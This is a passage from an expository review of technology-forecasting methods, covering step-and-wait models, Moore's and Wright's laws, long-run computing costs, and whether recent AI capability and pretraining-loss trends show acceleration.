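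Step And Wait's advantage looks even smaller in the results for individual technologies. With covariates, it was best or joint best on ten technologies. On five of those (arc lamps, optical discs, copper cable and two kinds of battery) its error was 0.00, almost certainly because performance stayed flat. It had a lower error than the exponential on 13 technologies and a higher error on 12. The mean error across the 25 technologies, calculated from the same results, is 0.41 for Step And Wait, 0.41 for the logistic and 0.42 for the exponential. Step And Wait has a much better median because it was very accurate on slow technologies, but large errors on fast ones raised its mean.

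Step And Wait did worst on LEDs, magneto-optical discs, laser printers and fibre optics, with average errors of about 3.4-fold to fivefold. The exponential also did badly on all four, but less so. This matters for computing, where forecasters mostly care about technologies that improve quickly. Among the five memory technologies, Step And Wait did better than the exponential on magnetic and optical storage and worse on the other three.

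Sood and colleagues also scored each error as a share of the technology's performance level. On that measure, Step And Wait scored 0.05 without covariates and 0.07 with them, and the latter is slightly worse than the 0.06 for a forecast of no change. Whether covariates help therefore depends on which of the two measures a forecaster uses.

Three of the 25 technologies entered the market between 2002 and 2004, so they had at most three years of training data. Step And Wait had errors of 0.04, 0.37 and 0.86 on these, against 0.09, 0.28 and 0.78 for the exponential. Step And Wait's ability to borrow information from the group should help most when a technology has so little history. These three cases don't show an advantage, but they are too few to settle much.

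All 25 forecasts in the test also cover the same five years, so a recession or a boom could have affected many of them together. Five years is also too short to test the slowest technologies, which may not take a single step in that time. A better test would start from many past dates, as Farmer and Lafond did, and include some ten- and twenty-year forecasts. Little such work seems to have followed. Tsai and colleagues reviewed 25 studies from the period up to 2022, and only the original study used Step And Wait. The economics index EconPapers lists only 14 citations of the article by Sood and colleagues.

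### What the covariates showed

The clearest pattern is that newer technologies took larger steps after shorter waits. Their estimated growth rates were also higher, with a correlation of over 0.6 between growth rate and the year a technology entered the market. Sood and colleagues attribute this to more researchers, better tools and higher research spending. But the oldest technologies include three kinds of lamp, while the newest include wireless links and computer memory, so part of the pattern may reflect differences between markets.

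When more technologies competed in a market, the steps were smaller and the waits longer. Sood and colleagues had considered that competition could either spur breakthroughs or slow progress by dividing a limited supply of money and researchers. The result fits the second prediction, although a market might also attract many technologies because none of them has made much progress.

The remaining effects were less consistent. Technologies that entered a market later than their rivals took smaller steps, with no clear difference in waits. Technologies that had already taken many steps had shorter waits, and those with a history of long waits took larger steps. Step sizes and waits also clustered by market, which suggests that a forecaster should draw mainly on data from other technologies in the same market.

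The statistical certainty of some of these results is hard to accept. The estimated effect of the introduction year on waits is 247 times its standard error, even though the dataset covers only 25 technologies, each with a single introduction year. The model may treat repeated steps of one technology as more independent than they are. The dataset also lacks figures for research spending, which Sood and colleagues expect would improve the forecasts.

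M'Hamdi and Jeong found in a much larger dataset, though, that extra covariates don't always help. They used 1.74 million product records from two distributors of electronic components to forecast which of 204 capabilities, such as memory clock speed, would take a substantial step in a given year. A simple model used four measures of the capability's own history, and a second model added twenty measures of the market, including manufacturers' shares and the growth in the number of products.

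The extra measures made the forecasts worse in 15 of 19 test years. The average score fell by 0.04 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The larger model was also overconfident. When it gave a 30% to 40% chance of a step, a step followed only 10% of the time. None of the twenty measures recorded prices, sales or research spending, so other measures could still help, but the result weakens the case for the kind that Sood and colleagues used.

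### The claim against Moore's law

Sood and colleagues conclude that Moore's law doesn't hold across markets, or even for magnetic storage. They compare the drift of each technology's fitted exponential with 0.46 for Moore's law (doubling every 18 months) and 0.64 for Kryder's law, a similar rule for hard disks (doubling every 13 months). Only fibre optics (0.44) and wireless links (0.60) come close to either. Magnetic storage has a drift of 0.31 and, by their estimate, took 28 months to double.

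The comparison shows that one fast rate doesn't fit lamps, batteries and printers. It is weaker as a test of Moore's law itself, which concerns integrated circuits, because the sample contains no processors and covers semiconductor memory only from 2002. The benchmark is also faster than Moore's own two-year doubling. That doubling corresponds to a drift of 0.35, which is not far above the estimate for magnetic storage.

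Whether magnetic storage follows the 18-month doubling rule also depends on the years chosen. The Computer History Museum's *HDD areal density reaches 1 terabit/sq. in* gives average growth of 41% a year from 1957 to 2015, which is almost exactly a doubling every two years. Within that span, growth slowed to about 25% a year for two decades and then recovered to 60%, or a doubling every 18 months. Lauhoff (2025) puts growth from 2012 to 2024 at 8% a year, a rate at which density would take nine years to double.

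### How strong the evidence for steps is

Data can look like a staircase even when the technology itself improves steadily. Any record of the best product so far stays flat between releases. Gaps in the data can also create apparent jumps: a technology with a steady drift of 0.40 appears to jump 3.3-fold if two consecutive years are missing. For this reason, *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* (2016) rejects earlier examples of dramatic jumps and argues that no study had shown statistically reliable ones.

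M'Hamdi and Jeong's data have fewer gaps of this kind, at least for products in distributors' catalogues. They examined 29 capabilities closely and defined a substantial advance as a rise of at least 26% between successive observations. Of the 63 episodes of advance, 49 (78%) lasted one year. In three-year windows that began with an advance, the first year accounted for an average of 79% of the total gain.

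Random yearly shocks could also produce these percentages, so they are not strong support for steps. In the wider set of 204 capabilities, substantial advances happened in 11% of the observations. If each year had an independent 11% chance of an advance, about 89% of episodes would last one year. With a 20% chance, 80% would. The first year's share is also high partly because the windows were selected to start with a large gain. The data do show that big improvements are rare in most years, so "no change" is a good one-year forecast.

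M'Hamdi and Jeong also could not tell from the waits when a technology was due for its next step. Once they allowed for slow changes in the rate of advance, none of their statistical tests of the timing met the threshold they had set.

In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) present stronger evidence against the simple model in which waits between records are independent. They collected 6.8 million attempts at 6,700 tasks in nine areas, from superconductors to Formula 1 racing, including 385 AI tasks. In all nine areas, a few very long waits contained most of the attempts. The waits were also related to one another. A task that had gone a long time without a record was likely to go longer before the next one, and records set in quick succession tended to be followed by more.

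Yin and Wang explain this pattern with a model that has two kinds of innovation. Most improvements refine one component of the current best solution. Each success opens another component to refine, which produces a burst of records. Occasionally someone starts over with a radical design. As the existing solution gets better, both kinds of attempt succeed less often, so the bursts give way to long waits.

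Step And Wait can reproduce some of this. Because w varies between technologies, the model predicts that a few will have very long waits, and a long past wait raises the forecast of the next one. But the model has no bursts for a given technology whose covariates stay the same. Three quick steps in a row give the same forecast as three short waits scattered through the record, if the average wait is the same.

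Yin and Wang count waits in attempts instead of years, which limits what their result implies for a calendar forecast. If the number of attempts each year grows, waits can lengthen in attempts but stay constant in years. Erdil and Sevilla (2023) report a discrepancy of this kind in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*. If people made independent attempts at a constant rate, with results drawn from a fixed distribution, the time between records should grow about 2.7-fold with each record. In video-game speedrunning and machine learning, the actual gaps stayed constant or grew slowly.

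### Steps in Nvidia's chips

AI chips come in generations, so it is natural to apply the model to their price-performance. Epoch AI's quarterly figures give each chip's performance per dollar, relative to an H100 at its 2025 price. The H100 was already on sale when the series began in the first quarter of 2023. Its Blackwell successor, the GB200, appeared in the fourth quarter of 2024, and an improved version, the GB300, in the second quarter of 2025.

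| New chip | Value before | Value after | Log step | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 0.90 | 1.72 | 0.65 | at least 7 quarters |
| GB300 | 1.74 | 2.30 | 0.28 | 2 quarters |

The two steps average 0.46, which is a 59% gain, and the waits average at least 4.5 quarters. Dividing the average step by the average wait gives a drift of at most 0.41 a year, or 51% growth. That is close to Epoch's fitted trend of 49%, but both estimates come largely from the same chips, so their agreement adds little evidence.

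A forecaster using these two steps alone would predict another 59% gain in about the third quarter of 2026. Almost nothing supports that date, since one wait was at least seven quarters and the other was two. With c at 2, as in the invented example, the group would supply half of the forecast, so the forecaster would need step and wait records from other chip makers. Much of the prediction would depend on which chip makers were included.

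The example also fits poorly with the assumption that performance is flat between steps. Epoch estimates that the price of H100s fell, so a dollar spent on them bought 13% more performance in the third quarter of 2024 than in the first quarter of 2023. Sood and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out such gradual gains and suggest adding slow growth during the waits. Buyers also switch to a new chip gradually, so the average performance per dollar spent doesn't jump.

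Even whether the steps exist depends on which chips are counted. In Epoch's figures, Amazon's Trainium2 had a value of about 4.2 in early 2024, and Google's TPU v6e reached about 5.7 by the third quarter of that year. If the record tracked the best value from any chip, neither Blackwell chip would be a step. But those values reflect Amazon's and Google's own costs, and outside buyers could not have bought at those prices.

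### Steps in AI capability

There seems to be no published study that fits a renewal-reward model to AI progress, with both the sizes of the steps and the waits between them. The data exist. Epoch AI lists successive record scores on its capability index since the first reasoning models:

| Record model | Release date | Score | Step | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 12, 2024 | 136.6 | | |
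| o1 | December 17, 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 | 96 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 31, 2025 | 144.6 | 2.0 | 104 days |
| o3 | April 16, 2025 | 147.1 | 2.4 | 16 days |

These scores are estimates, and the 90% intervals of neighbouring records from o1 onwards overlap. A small step could therefore be measurement error, which Step And Wait would treat as real progress. Companies also choose their release dates, so a wait of 16 days reflects two companies' schedules more than how fast capability grew that April. Epoch AI notes that more frequent releases can by themselves make progress look faster. To check its trend estimates, it also drew straight lines between records instead of flat waits, and its main conclusions held.

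Erdil and Sevilla come closest to a fitted model, but they model only the sizes of steps in AI performance. They used 435 machine-learning benchmarks with 1,552 record improvements up to November 2021. Their model gives each benchmark its own typical step size, as a random effect, and assumes that steps shrink at the same rate on all benchmarks. The fourth improvement is typically about 45% as large as the first, on a logistic scale. Sood and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear effect of the number of past steps on step size.

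For 254 benchmarks, Erdil and Sevilla hid the last improvement and predicted it from the earlier ones. The error was 16.9%, against 24.0% for a forecast of no change. This test is easier than the one used for Step And Wait, because it includes only cases in which an improvement occurred, so the no-change forecast was always wrong. The top of the model's 95% range for the size of the next step is about 54 times the bottom.

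*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a theoretical model with random waits between improvements. Each improvement multiplies AI capability. The waits are memoryless, but the rate of improvements can rise with capability. If the rate stays constant, the model is an ordinary renewal-reward process. Li and colleagues didn't fit the model to data, and they state that its numerical examples are not forecasts.

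Their mathematics does show that evidence about waits accumulates slowly. They calculate how many waits an observer needs to distinguish a constant rate from one that rises by a fixed percentage with each step. For a rise of 10% per step and a 5% chance of mistaking either case for the other, their formula gives about 15 waits, even if the observer already knows the starting rate and the size of the possible rise. Nvidia's chips provide only two waits and the capability index three, far too few to make this distinction.

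*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives two reasons why large steps in single methods could also be invisible in a broad measure of AI. If progress needs several problems to be solved together, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If different advances can substitute for one another, total progress is a sum of many contributions, and their ups and downs partly cancel. With ten equal and independent contributions, the total would be about a third as volatile as each part. Real advances in AI share hardware, researchers and ideas, so their ups and downs cancel less.

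The paper also cites Yudkowsky's argument for an exception. If gains in AI ability make further gains easier to find, a series of small steps could come so quickly that they would look like one large jump.

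## The view that progress is speeding up

On the fourth view, the growth rate itself rises, so a performance series bends upwards even on a logarithmic scale. A common argument for this is that progress feeds back on itself, because engineers use computers to design better computers, and AI systems may come to do much of the research on their successors. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks AI could help bring a burst of advances in training algorithms as early as 2027. Another argument is that long records of computing contain periods of much faster growth than before, when a forecaster who had extended the earlier rate would have predicted far too little progress.

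### The cost of computation since 1850

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) collected prices and speeds for 253 computing devices, from the abacus to the personal computers of 2006, and compared them with calculating by hand. No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, so Nordhaus linked several: addition times for early machines, formulas combining arithmetic speed and memory for mid-century ones, and benchmark programs for later ones.

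Adjusted for inflation, the cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006. To find out when it fell, Nordhaus fitted a line to the logarithm of cost and let its slope change in 1945 and every ten years after that.

| Period | Yearly fall in log cost | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.006 | over a century |
| 1945–1955 | 0.451 | 18 months |
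| 1955–1965 | 0.425 | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 0.363 | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 0.216 | 39 months |
| 1985–1995 | 0.743 | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 0.608 | 14 months |

There is a clear break in the trend around the Second World War. A statistical test dates it to 1944, although neighbouring years fit nearly as well. The data from before then are poor. Nordhaus found 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered the price and performance figures reasonably reliable for only 12, and estimates of early performance differ by up to a factor of three. Errors of that size could not create the break, because a threefold improvement takes less than two and a half years at the post-war rate.

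Linking different tests could also have distorted the trend, so Nordhaus arranged a direct check. A personal computer did a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications, and its speed was 470 billion times that of hand calculation, compared with 410 billion in the linked index.

The table is better evidence for sudden changes of pace than for a steady speed-up. Progress slowed gradually over the four decades after 1945, more than tripled in speed in the decade from 1985, then slowed again. Nordhaus could not explain the slow period. The yearly fall in log cost averaged 0.37 from 1945 to 1980 and 0.64 afterwards. This looks like acceleration mainly because the second span begins near the end of the slow period. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) accounted for new chip types and cloud computing and found that costs were still falling rapidly, but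 more slowly since the mid-2010s.

### Six records that bend upwards

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested for acceleration in Koh and Magee's records of storing, moving and processing information. They used six series, five of which begin in the nineteenth century, and kept only the measurements that beat every earlier one. They then fitted a family of curves that includes the exponential as a special case:

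log performance = (1/λ) × log(1 + λ(α + βt)) + error

Here t is the date, α and β set the curve's position and speed, and λ sets its shape. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. If λ is negative, the growth rate rises over time and the doubling time shortens by 0.693 × |λ| years every year. With λ at −0.1, for example, the doubling time shortens by about 25 days every year.

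The estimate of λ was negative and statistically significant in all six series. Nagy and colleagues also allowed neighbouring errors to be correlated. Without this, a run of good years can be mistaken for a change in trend.

A doubling time that shrinks by a fixed amount each year must eventually reach zero, and the curve becomes infinite at that date. Nagy and colleagues calculated the date for each series but found the uncertainties far too large for the dates to mean much. No real technology can reach infinite performance, so the curve must fail before then, even if it fits the past perfectly.

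They also derived the curve from a theory of invention. If an innovation has many separate requirements, it arrives when the last one is met, and the mathematics of these latest dates leads to the same family of curves. But the theory allows λ to be negative, zero or positive, so the conclusion that progress is accelerating rests only on the data.

### Three curves that agree on the past

Nagy and colleagues compared the hyperbola, the curve with a negative λ, with two other ways of describing a rising growth rate. In the formulas, Y is performance and the other letters are constants to be fitted.

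- **Break in slope:** log Y = a + b × t, with a larger b after the break. Growth is exponential on both sides.
- **Double exponential:** log Y = a + e^(c + θt). The growth rate rises by the same percentage every year.
- **Hyperbola:** Y = A / (T − t)^c. The growth rate is c/(T − t), and Y becomes infinite in year T.

The curves in the invented example below agree exactly in years 0, 10 and 20. The break is in year 10, and the hyperbola becomes infinite in year 40.

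| Year | Break in slope | Double exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 15 | 135 | 113 | 110 |
| 20 (last data) | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 30 | 59,000 | 310,000 | 1,050,000 |
| 40 | 3.4 million | 980 million | infinite |

In year 15, the highest curve is 23% above the lowest, a difference of about 0.2 in natural logarithms. By Farmer and Lafond's figures, a technology that improves this fast has yearly shocks of about 0.3 on the same scale, so the data could not reliably distinguish between the curves. Yet for the ten years after the data end, the curves give growth of 58-fold, 300-fold and 1,000-fold. An ordinary exponential drawn through the values for years 0 and 20 would give 32-fold.

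The real records were just as inconclusive. On a score that penalises extra parameters, the broken line did better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, and the double exponential did worse than the hyperbola in four. But the differences were too small to rank the three models, and Nagy and colleagues could reject only the plain exponential. Despite the broken line's good scores, they doubted that it would forecast well, because a forecaster who allows one break has no reason to rule out another. They also warned that all these comparisons measure only the fit to past data.

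### Steeper trends in AI capability

AI data series are much shorter, but several have become steeper. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year before a break in 2024 and by about 15.5 points a year after it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found nearly the same proportional increase on its own scale, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, with the break in April 2024.

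The latest record is above even the faster trend of 15.5 points a year. Extending that trend from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 gives about 170 for November 2026, and extending it from o3's 147 in April 2025 gives about 172. Epoch reported a record of 174 that month, for Claude Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence of a further speed-up, because the gap is only two to four points and Epoch changed its method of fitting the index in the same month, but it does count against a return to the old rate.

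The doubling time of METR's time horizon has changed by a similar proportion, from seven months to 3.6 months in the November 2026 estimate. METR's first report noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, but *METR Time Horizons* points out that only six data points supported the faster rate. Later data on models from 2024 and 2025 gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months, nearly the same as the November figure. The horizon's growth therefore seems to have sped up once and then continued at a steady exponential rate. If the doubling time had kept shrinking as quickly as it did around 2024, it would now be well below three months.

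In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curves, including all three forms above, on four measures of AI capability. It judged them mainly by their error in hindcasts up to six months ahead. On three measures (the index, the logarithm of the time horizon and a combined mathematics score), curves that speed up clearly beat a single straight line. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, did best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

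Several other accelerating curves fit each measure almost as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not focused on in recent training. The benchmark also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models appeared, which makes a break hard to detect.

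### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

A larger break appeared in November 2026 in a different kind of data, pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts the next word fragment, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code, and proposed loss as a shared measure for safety standards.

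Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a broken line to the 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct next fragment of text rose by about 2% a year at the old rate and about 17% a year at the new one. On the fitted line, loss fell by about 0.12 between February and mid-November, which would have taken over five years at the old rate.

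This was surprising because, as Cotra and Denain note, standard scaling laws (formulas that predict loss from model size and the amount of training) suggest that the fall should slow. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures as evidence against the idea that pretraining can yield no further gains.

A less dramatic explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then apply the delayed research and its unused computing power together. A delay like this makes the early slope of a broken line too shallow and the late slope too steep. Over the whole period from 2022, the average fall was about 0.045 a year, roughly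 twice the early rate and less than a third of the late one. gw treats this as the default explanation, not as established fact.

### How a break can mislead

Anyone who searches a noisy series for the date with the sharpest change of slope will usually find one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested its method on simulated data with no acceleration, and the method falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time on average. If a doubling of pace was as likely as not beforehand, and the method never missed a real one, a positive result would raise the probability only to 72%. In the real data, the pace increased 1.95-fold at the break, just short of the twofold increase the paper required for a detection.

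Epoch AI's later comparison is stronger evidence because it tested the curves on models that were not used to fit them. But hindsight still influenced the choice of curves, since nobody would have proposed separate lines for reasoning and other models before reasoning models existed.

There are also few data points, because only AI models that set a record or come close to it give much information about the frontier. Fitting a broken line means estimating four numbers (a starting level, two slopes and the date the slope changes), and OpenAI's loss series has 13 points.

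A one-time gain from a new training method can look like a lasting change of slope if it arrives gradually. Suppose the index grows by 8 points a year and reinforcement learning for reasoning adds another 11 points, spread evenly over 18 months. The index would rise by about 15 points a year during those months, then by 8 a year again. This explanation has become harder to defend as the faster trend has continued. Between April 2024 and November 2026, the faster trend added about 20 points more than the old rate would have, so the one-time gain would have to be at least that large and spread over more than two and a half years.

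A gain could last that long if companies adopted the method at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), nostalgebraist argues that the index's break in 2024 reflects a change at OpenAI, whose progress roughly doubled in pace and put it in the lead. Anthropic's pace did not change then, but it doubled similarly in late 2025, after which Anthropic took the lead. On this account, each company sped up once, about twofold, and the frontier did not become four times as fast. Some people attribute Anthropic's change to AI coding agents that speed up research. nostalgebraist thinks a simpler explanation is that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI, since nobody credited coding agents with the earlier break.

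Anthropic's index scores are also consistent with a jump followed by faster progress. METR had argued against a jump alone. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart of the scores, which includes unreleased models, and found that a jump with the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, matched the points well.

The most basic difficulty is that acceleration depends on the scale, since rescaling the scores can turn a straight line into a curve without changing the order of the models. If a point on the capability index had become twice as easy to gain since 2024, a constant pace of improvement would produce the observed break. The time horizon has natural units, but doubling the time a task takes humans doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. This unevenness probably doesn't explain the steeper trend. Fithian also estimated each model's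 ability without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, the results were almost identical to METR's horizons. Fithian's tasks extend to about 30 hours, and difficulty could rise faster or slower beyond that length.

### How independent the series are

People who think progress is accelerating can reply that a flaw in one scale would not make several series speed up at once. The index and the time horizon use different tasks and units, yet both roughly doubled their pace in 2024. When Epoch launched the index, it gave a conversion of 5 points for each doubling of the horizon. At that rate, the index's growth of 8 points a year before the change and 15.5 after it corresponds to doubling times of 7.5 and 3.9 months, close to what METR measured.

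This agreement makes it less likely that an error in either scale explains the speed-up. But both series track the same companies' models, and both emphasise work that a computer can check. Epoch AI's mathematics score also overlaps with the index, because both include FrontierMath problems. The three series are therefore good evidence that progress sped up in programming and mathematics, but much weaker evidence about other kinds of work. WeirdML, the one series from a more unusual setting, did not speed up.

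Pretraining loss is more independent because it does not depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. For the same reason, it does not confirm the break of 2024. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, so most of the gain that steepened the index did not appear in the loss. In 2026, the loss series broke from its trend while the Epoch index and a METR index called MCI did not, according to METR researchers cited in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They tentatively suggest that models differ in how well they use several output tokens. Loss measures the prediction of one token at a time, whereas benchmark answers can draw on thousands.

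The breaks of 2024 and 2026 are therefore better counted as two separate speed-ups than as one speed-up detected repeatedly. Two speed-ups in two years could mean that progress keeps accelerating, or that new methods and delayed projects occasionally produce a burst.

### Telling a jump from continuing acceleration

The next two years of index scores could distinguish between the main possibilities. The table starts from the record score of 174. For continuing acceleration, it assumes the growth rate doubles every two and a half years, which is roughly the time since the first break.

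| Explanation | Growth after November 2026 | November 2027 | November 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time gain, now complete | 8 points a year | 182 | 190 |
| Lasting break in slope | 15.5 points a year | 190 | 205 |
| Continuing acceleration | 15.5 points a year and rising | 192 | 215 |

A year should be enough to notice a return to the old rate, but it would not be enough to distinguish a lasting break from continuing acceleration. Those two cases differ by two points after one year, which is within the usual uncertainty of a score, and by ten points after two years.

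If gw's explanation is right, OpenAI's loss should fall more slowly once the company has used up its delayed research and spare computing power. If loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year through several more generations of models, catching up will no longer explain it. Kaplan has also published Anthropic's loss curve. A general improvement in pretraining should eventually appear in both companies' curves, but a backlog at OpenAI should affect only its own.

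Tests of acceleration over short periods can't make these distinctions. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which compares AI companies' definitions of dangerous acceleration, includes a threshold of progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. On the index, that means a gain of about 19 points in a quarter, which a single jump of 15.5 points on top of ordinary growth would produce. Anthropic's definition requires only a doubling of the rate of progress, but the automation of research must also be a plausible cause of much of it. Trend curves can't show whether that condition is met, because checking it requires evidence from inside the companies, such as how much of the work on a new model was done by earlier models.

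## The view that production and research effort drive hardware progress

The fifth view is that people improve a technology by making it and by studying how to make it better. On this view, the date predicts performance only because production and research budgets have usually grown at a fairly steady rate, and progress would slow if that growth stopped. Sudden changes of pace would then be less puzzling, because companies can expand production and research quickly.

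### Wright's law

The best-known version of this view dates from 1936, when Theodore Wright studied the cost of building aeroplanes. Wright's law is that unit cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles:

unit cost = cost of the first unit × (cumulative production)^(−b)

fall in cost per doubling = 1 − 2^(−b)

Wright's figure was a cost reduction of about 20% with each doubling of the total number built, which makes b about 0.32. If the 100th aeroplane costs $1 million, the 200th costs $800,000, the 400th $640,000 and the 800th $512,000.

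Economists usually explain this as learning by doing, meaning that workers and managers find better methods as they gain experience. But cumulative production also tends to rise with investment in machinery and research, so the law can hold even if experience contributes little.

### Why it is hard to tell from Moore's law

Wright's law doesn't mention the date, but it predicts an exponential fall in cost over time whenever cumulative production grows exponentially:

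1. If cumulative production grows at a rate g, it is e^(gt) times its present level after t years.
2. Wright's law raises that growth factor to the power −b, so cost is (e^(gt))^(−b) times its present level.
3. This equals e^(−bgt), which is an exponential with a drift of −bg.

Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979. The estimates that Lafond and colleagues made for hardware show how closely it can hold:

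| | Transistors | DRAM | Hard disks | Laser diodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| Fall in cost per doubling | 44% | 38% | 47% | 17% |
| Yearly growth in log cumulative production (g) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| b × g | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Yearly fall in log cost | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.29 |

The last two rows nearly agree except for laser diodes, whose production grew very unevenly. Production of most technologies is somewhat uneven, but adding it up over time smooths out the fluctuations. For hard disks, the standard deviation of yearly growth was 0.31 for production but only 0.13 for cumulative production. A forecaster with a short record therefore sees two nearly straight lines on a logarithmic scale and can't tell whether cost follows cumulative production or time.

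The two laws disagree only when production leaves its old path. With the transistor estimates, they give these falls in cost over ten years:

| Future production | Wright's law | Moore's law |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative production grows as before | 140-fold | 150-fold |
| Cumulative production grows half as fast | 12-fold | 150-fold |
| Yearly production stays at its latest level | 6-fold | 150-fold |

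### A contest between six laws

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six formulas on cost and production records for 62 technologies. The records each covered 10 to 39 years.

| Law | What predicts cost |
|---|---|
| Moore | The date |
| Wright | Cumulative production |
| Lagged Wright | Cumulative production a year earlier |
| Goddard | Yearly production (economies of scale) |
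| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and yearly production |
| Nordhaus | Cumulative production and the date |

Nagy and colleagues ran hindcasts from every possible past date, fitting each formula to all the earlier data. Instead of averaging the overlapping errors, they fitted a model to the square root of the absolute error in log cost, which grew roughly in a straight line with the forecast lead:

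root error = intercept + slope × forecast lead

The model gives each law its own intercept and slope, then adjusts both by amounts specific to each technology. It estimates these adjustments by partial pooling across all 62 technologies. It also allows for correlation between forecasts with nearby starting or target dates. The model needs only 16 parameters, whereas estimating the adjustments separately for each technology would take 124 parameters for the adjustments alone.

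Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. For all the laws, the square root of the error in log cost grew by about 0.025 for each additional year ahead, so the error itself rose by a larger amount each year. For example, if the square root were 0.20 one year ahead, it would be 0.425 ten years ahead, and the errors would be 0.04 and 0.18.

Goddard's law forecast significantly worse over short horizons, which suggests that past production matters as well as the current scale of factories. The Sinclair formula did worse over long horizons, probably because of its extra parameter. Nagy and colleagues dropped the Nordhaus formula from the final comparison because it fitted the past well but forecast badly, as one would expect of a formula that has to separate the effects of two predictors that rise together.

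Forecast errors grew slightly faster under Moore's law than under Wright's law as forecasts reached further ahead, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant. Differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between the laws, so the likely error depends much more on the product, such as beer or memory chips, than on the formula used.

The hindcasts that Wright's law narrowly won also used the actual production figures for the period being forecast. A real forecaster would not have those figures but would know the date, which is all Moore's law needs.

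### Wright's law as a random walk

Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison on 51 technologies with a model in which shocks last:

yearly change in log cost = −b × yearly change in log cumulative production + shock

They estimated b from five yearly changes at a time and again assumed that future production was known. Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's, mostly at the longest forecast horizons, where they had few forecasts. The two laws usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts, so averaging their forecasts would remove little of the error.

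Their mathematics explains the near-tie. In Wright's version, the normalised squared error for a lead of τ years is

τ + (total growth in log cumulative production over the lead)² / (sum of squared past yearly growth)

If cumulative production always grows at the same rate, this formula reduces to the random-walk formula for Moore's law, τ + τ²/m. Uneven growth makes b easier to estimate because it shows how cost responds to more or less production. Cumulative transistor production grew so regularly that the ten-year value falls only from 30 to about 29.

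For hardware alone, Wright's law has no clear advantage over Moore's law. The standard deviation of the unexplained yearly variation in cost is slightly lower under Wright's law for transistors (0.226 against 0.240), almost the same for DRAM, and higher for hard disks (0.364 against 0.314) and laser diodes (0.227 against 0.202).

Some of the estimates of b are also doubtful, because few records begin with the first unit ever made. Lafond and colleagues estimated earlier production by assuming it had always grown at its average rate in the record. For milk, this gives an 83% fall in cost per doubling, with doublings about a century apart, which is hard to interpret as learning. The correction matters much less for transistors, because almost all transistors ever made are recent.

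Other studies disagree about how much production matters. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Stephan Alberth in which the experience curve was far better than a time trend, but they also cite Funk and Magee's finding that technologies can improve a great deal before anyone sells them in quantity. That finding is a serious problem for a strict reading of Wright's law, but not for the broader view that production and research effort both drive progress, since laboratories were presumably working on the technologies at the time.

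### Does production make costs fall?

Even a perfect fit to Wright's law wouldn't show that production lowers cost, because lower prices also lead people to buy more. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, explain the problem with a model by Nordhaus. Cost falls at a rate a for outside reasons, plus b times the growth of cumulative production. Demand grows at a rate d for outside reasons, plus ε times the fall in cost. Solving the two equations together gives

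yearly fall in log cost = (a + bd) / (1 − bε)

yearly growth in log production = (aε + d) / (1 − bε)

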